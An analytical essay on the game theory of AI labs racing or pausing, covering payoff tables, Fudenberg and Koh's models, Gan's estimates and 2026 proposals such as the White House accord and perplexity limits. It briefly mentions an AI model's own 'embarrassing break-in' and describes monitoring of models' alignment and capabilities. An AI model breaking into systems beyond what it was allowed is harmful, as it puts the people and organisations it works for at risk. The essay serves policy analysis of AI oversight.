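Labs might slow down without a law requiring it if each expected the others to do the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why a joint pause is so hard to arrange.

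### Two games that look alike

The answer depends on what a lab would do if its rivals really stopped. Suppose two labs are level and each is worth 100. If one goes on developing alone, it will be worth 140 and the other 50. If both go on, they stay level and are still worth 100 each, because they compete for the same customers. But going on also risks a disaster that would leave both with nothing, and the risk is the same whether one lab goes on or both do. If that risk is 20 per cent, the labs can expect these values:

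| | Lab B stops | Lab B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A stops | A 100, B 100 | A 40, B 112 |
| Lab A goes on | A 112, B 40 | A 80, B 80 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Lab A does better by going on whatever B does, since it gets 112 instead of 100 if B stops and 80 instead of 40 if B goes on. The same is true of B, so both go on and get 80, though each would have got 100 if both had stopped. A promise to stop won't hold unless something punishes the lab that breaks it.

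Now suppose the risk is 40 per cent and nothing else has changed:

| | Lab B stops | Lab B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A stops | A 100, B 100 | A 30, B 84 |
| Lab A goes on | A 84, B 30 | A 60, B 60 |

This is a coordination problem. If B stops, A would rather stop too, because going on alone is worth only 84. If B goes on, A would rather go on. There are two equilibria, one where both labs stop and one where both go on, so the labs need confidence in each other more than they need penalties. In this example, the dilemma becomes a coordination problem when the risk passes about 29 per cent.

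The answers that Hassabis and Amodei gave don't show which game they are in. In both tables, each lab prefers stopping together to racing together, so any lab would welcome a joint stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that no lab could brake alone without losing too much ground, but that is also true in both tables. It would be more revealing to ask whether a lab would stay stopped once its rivals had stopped and it could go on without them.

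### When a firm has reason to stop

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. The risk of a disaster, which would wipe out both firms' profits forever, depends only on how far the leading firm has gone and ends once both have stopped.

Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2 per cent from then on, provided its rival stood still. If the hazard is 1 per cent a month, the firm gains more than it risks and carries on. If the hazard is 3 per cent, it stops. In general, a firm whose rival stands still stops when

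$$\lambda(t) \ge \frac{\partial \ln \pi(t, t')}{\partial t}$$

where λ(*t*) is the hazard when the firm's technology has reached level *t*. The right-hand side is the proportional rise in its profit π from going slightly further while its rival stays at *t*′.

Until two equally advanced firms reach that point, each would carry on even if the other stopped, as in the prisoner's dilemma. After it, they face a coordination problem, which they can solve if they see each other stop. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will have no reason to go on alone and will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race therefore never goes past this point. They also prove that it goes at least as far as a firm would go if its rival had never begun, because in their model a stronger rival makes each further step more valuable.

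Even so, the race can be dangerous. Suppose two labs split a fixed market, and a month's lead would raise a lab's share from 50 to 51 per cent, and so its profit by 2 per cent. Suppose also that the monthly chance of a disaster starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every month of development. The labs stop after 20 months at the latest. A lab whose rival had never begun would stop after about 14 months. The total chance of a disaster is therefore between 10 and 18 per cent. Since the market is fixed, the two labs together gain nothing from this risk and would do best to stop at the start.

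These results assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If the news travels very slowly, the firms may never stop, because neither expects the other to notice its stop in time to do any good. Disaster is then certain eventually. If the news travels faster, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, so the race may run past the earlier limit by an amount at most proportional to the average delay.

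Trust matters too. In the second table, a lab should stop only if it thinks its rival is at least 65 per cent likely to stop. If the risk of disaster were 60 per cent, it would need to be only 31 per cent sure. Fudenberg and Koh model distrust as the suspicion that a rival is irrational and will never stop. They look at firms that would each stop immediately if the other did, and find three outcomes:

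| Trust in the rival | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low | Both firms race until disaster strikes |
| Middling | Both may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects |
| High | Two rational firms very rarely race forever |

At high trust, halving the odds that a rival is irrational cuts the chance of an endless race to roughly a quarter. At middling trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection solves this because a firm that stops first is alone only briefly.

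Even a rational rival lab will refuse to stop if its managers think the danger is imaginary.

### Keeping pace with safety

Labs that pace themselves slow down and then carry on, rather than stopping for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models this by letting each firm change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily in the model, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle, and the hazard usually grows as the firm moves further beyond that limit.

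Firms that develop AI no faster than safety work allows avoid the hazard of racing but give up some growth. Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 3 per cent a month if both raced and by 1 per cent if both kept pace with safety. They are better off keeping pace if racing would expose them to a constant hazard of catastrophe of more than 2 per cent a month. But either firm could grow faster still by racing while the other held back, so agreeing that pacing is better isn't enough to make both slow down.

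Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when the hazard is low, and only pacing can last when it is high. In between, firms may end up doing either. When the hazard is high, a firm that pauses falls behind, but its rival, now the lone leader, can lower its own risk by waiting. The threat of returning to a race can also keep both firms to a slower pace.

Faster safety progress and more patient owners both make pacing easier to sustain. But firms can get stuck in a race even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they do. Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals learn about a new capability only when a lab releases it, a lab that breaks its promise can build a lead before anyone responds.

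Both papers assume that the firms agree on the size of the risk, but real labs may not. Gan cites median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers, and 75 per cent for AI development at full speed with little safety work, though these figures don't measure quite the same thing. A lab that puts the risk at 40 per cent fits the second table and would stop if its rival did. One that puts it at 20 per cent on the same evidence fits the first table and would continue even if its rival stopped, so a single optimistic lab could keep the race going.

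### What one lab can do alone

Gan worked out what happens if only one of three racing labs holds back. All three start with half their compute in capability research and a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

| Research share of the lab that holds back | Research share its rivals then choose | Risk if only one lab holds back | Risk if a rule holds all three to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
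| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab alone achieves 27 to 30 per cent of what the common rule achieves, a little less than its one-third share of the industry. That is worth having, but cutting research lowers the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. By Gan's formulas, that chance would fall from a third to about a fifth if the lab cut its research to 10 per cent, and to about 1 per cent if it cut its research to 0.06 per cent.

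When one AI lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. With three labs, a slight slowdown by one leads the others to slow only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab keeps no matter who wins. With five labs, the prize must be worth more than fifteen times what each lab keeps. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

AI companies don't appear to have delayed training in 2026 in response to one another. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's two-week training pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold, and that Anthropic said it did not need to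 slow down. Anthropic did postpone a training run in November, but without a promise from anyone else to do the same.

A lab in a pure prisoner's dilemma would never delay training. Either part of the danger falls on the lab itself, as with an embarrassing break-in by its own AI model, or a delay of a few weeks hurts its chances less than models of the race suggest. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, though, arriving six weeks late would lower one lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to 31 per cent.

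### The proposals of autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators voluntarily, and governments should require other frontier labs to do the same. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and thinks no promise about the pace of development can be verified without them. Second, AI companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and its allies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

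He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was the Hugging Face attack, which is evidence that the danger is greater. The other was that AI has begun to speed up its own development. That adds to the danger but also to the profit from going further, so it could leave the labs in a prisoner's dilemma.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Gan describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

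1. Internal controls that monitor its models' alignment and their capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law. It also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from racing as before. Audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work, but the labs would offset part of that reduction by going faster. If audits made safety research 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the old speed, but only to 66 per cent once the labs had sped up.

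Gan's model leaves out the problems an auditor might catch, such as a dangerous AI system that the company's own staff had missed. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, outside inspection would also help if each lab quickly learned from it what its rivals were doing. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it may do little to keep labs informed about their rivals.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Lotz reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

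If a lab finished such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep its best model out of this research about 12 per cent of the time, and the proposed law would keep it out half to three quarters of the time. A lab in a coordination problem would act this way, doing a little alone and offering to do much more if everyone had to. But a lab that wanted to look careful without giving up much might also choose 14 days.

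Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei as saying in the essay that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Companies would still owe damages only if they had failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

OpenAI published its proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only when there are enough safeguards for the next step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This resembles the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms advance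 as far as safety allows and then wait. But Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. But publishing the score shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

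Anthropic responded within days. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks the score is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It measures a model after its first stage of training, on text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore use that later stage to make a model more capable without changing its score.

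Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models' scores did (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of the leading labs' models, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the same may not be true of them, especially once labs could improve their models only without lowering perplexity.

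| Proposal | Companies covered | Limit on speed | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | None | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic | 14 days before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | Embedded evaluators |
| Amodei's outline for a law | Frontier labs under US law | A wait of 60 to 90 days, plus pacing | Audits and embedded evaluators |
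| OpenAI's shared limits | Labs that agree to them | A ceiling on capability that rises with safeguards | Perplexity, with no named checker |

A waiting period is hard for outsiders to check because it concerns what a lab does with a model before releasing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its compute. Evaluators inside several labs could use these figures to tell each lab whether the others were keeping their promises, without revealing how anyone's models work. That would shorten the delay that makes stopping risky in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

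### Competition law and China

Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking competition law. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, meaning that a court weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend under this rule than agreements on prices or output. A limit on research speed falls somewhere in between, since it protects the public but also delays better products.

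The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and even this could raise antitrust concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, cited by Gan. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that set the pace directly would avoid most of the problem, because the labs would be following the law rather than an agreement with one another. Under Pachocki's plan, each lab would adopt the limits individually, which is probably safer legally than a joint agreement but gives each lab less assurance that its rivals will comply.

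No American law can bind a Chinese lab. If Chinese developers are six months behind and moving at the same speed, American labs could wait six months in total before losing their lead. Anthropic's delay would use up about a quarter of that time if every American lab matched it. Gan's common rule adds 51 months, which is more than eight times the length of the lead.

Amodei calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would restrict chip exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety, and he welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz supports three chip bills that Amodei favours, and agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Export controls could lengthen that lead and so allow more time for pacing. But they may also make China's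 government, which already distrusts America, less willing to believe that American labs would stop.

### The case against an agreement

Karpf asks why the industry should set its own pace, especially under a plan from the company that was leading the race. He thinks an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he objects to the industry writing the rules. Other critics, including Doctorow and a writer named Horowitz, whom *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

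Whether a limit protects the leading lab depends on its form. Suppose the leader has a capability score of 100, its follower has 80, and each gains 10 points a month. With a ceiling of 110, the follower catches up in three months. If a rule instead halves everyone's speed, the gap stays at 20 points, and the follower needs four months instead of two to reach the leader's present level. OpenAI's ceiling would therefore help followers catch up. So would a law modelled on Anthropic's waiting period, which applies only to models that advance the frontier. A ceiling would still hurt a newcomer with a better idea, because the newcomer couldn't overtake the established labs by building a more capable model.

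The effect on prices is uncertain. If a common rule could add no more than a year to development, the labs in Gan's model would cut research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of their compute. The share for customers would rise from 45 to about 87 per cent, which could make existing models cheaper. But customers would wait longer for better models, and a lab that no longer feared a rival's next release might charge more. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show which effect would be larger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits, also credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

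An agreement may also fail because some companies never join it. In the first table, a lab that refuses to stop is worth 80 if everyone races and 112 if its rival stops. The more labs stop, the more an outsider that thinks the risk is low can gain by continuing. In the second table, a lab is also worth more if it continues alone (84) than if everyone races (60), but it is worth 100 if it stops with the others. A lab in that position would join if it believed the others would keep their word.
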